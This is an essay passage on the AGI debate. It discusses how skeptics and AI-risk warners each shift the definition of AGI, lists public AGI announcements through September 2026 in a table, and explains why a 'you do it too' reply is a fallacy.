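People who warn about AI risk think they face the harsher standard. Barnett and colleagues insisted in their essay that only empirical evidence should count, and a commenter objected. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude any argument about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

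Both complaints may be accurate, because Zitron is mostly describing journalists and the warners are mostly describing critics who have read their arguments. But people are also poor judges of whether they are treated fairly. In 1985 Robert Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television coverage of a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the coverage was biased against its own side.

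### Goalposts moved closer

Critics usually accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts further away, but enthusiasts can also move them closer. The AGI goalpost is especially easy to move because people have never agreed on what the term means. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the term's popularity gives a false impression of agreement, and that AI developers favor definitions of intelligence that are convenient for testing or selling their products. OpenAI's 2018 definition was demanding, since it required systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

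Since 2023, several people have announced that AGI is here, using easier definitions or none.

| Date | Who | What they announced | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Alexander | GPT-4 "sort of qualifies" | The kind of AI that most people had thought was decades away |
| October 2023 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, AI researchers | AGI is already here | Breadth across subjects, tasks and languages |
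| March 2026 | Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | AGI has arrived | Roughly, an AI that could run a $1 billion company |
| 3 September 2026 | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | He believes OpenAI has reached AGI | Left to users |
| 6 September 2026 | Huang | AGI has arrived | None |

The September announcements followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman says that in his personal opinion OpenAI has reached AGI, but he leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. OpenAI had its own definition, and he could have said whether Astra met it.

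Huang announced in March that AGI had arrived and announced it again in September, which is hard to reconcile unless the definition changed in between. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived again again* notes that he has also called the milestone senseless, and that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. On the day of the second announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

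A lower standard is sometimes legitimate. Researchers began using the term AGI in the early 2000s to distinguish their goal from programs that could do only one thing. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig stayed close to that older meaning when they argued that language models are already general. Skeptics who discounted Deep Blue for its narrowness should admit that today's language models are general in this sense, whatever else they think the models lack.

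Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang never defined AGI, but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts the other way. Marcus had helped write a definition based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, but was now citing the ten tasks in his bet, some of which go far beyond that. He didn't invent the harder tasks in response to Astra, since he made the bet with Brundage in December 2024 and the definition came out the following October. But he now has two published standards, one much easier than the other, and he could settle the matter by saying whether Astra meets the easier one.

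The less demanding definitions also cause confusion about risk. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) describes AGI as the technology that people once imagined would both destroy and enrich civilization. But the people who feared destruction were mostly thinking of machines that could outwit all of humanity. If Astra counts as AGI only because the definition has become less demanding, a quiet autumn after its release doesn't refute them.

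The same rule applies to warners. A warner who counts GPT-4 as AGI to show that progress beat expectations can't also say that the danger begins with AGI, unless they treat every quiet year since 2023 as evidence against the danger. They can choose an easy or a hard definition of AGI, but they have to use the same one for both claims.

### "You do it too"

A person accused of moving the goalposts can often reply, truthfully, that the accuser does it too. Logicians call this reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", and count it as a fallacy when someone uses it as a defense. Huang's failure to give a definition doesn't strengthen the argument of a skeptic who can't say what would count as intelligence, and Pinker's failure to give dates doesn't help someone who warns about AI risk but resets the deadline every year.

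Catching one side in an evasion does not show that the other side is right. Capability skeptics and warners would both be wrong if AI turned out to be as capable as the warners think and as harmless as Andreessen expects.

Comparing the two sides can only show that someone is being inconsistent. A person who rejects the warners' excuses but accepts the skeptics' could become consistent by rejecting both or by accepting both. Accepting every excuse would be even-handed, but nobody could then learn anything from a test or a year without the predicted harm.
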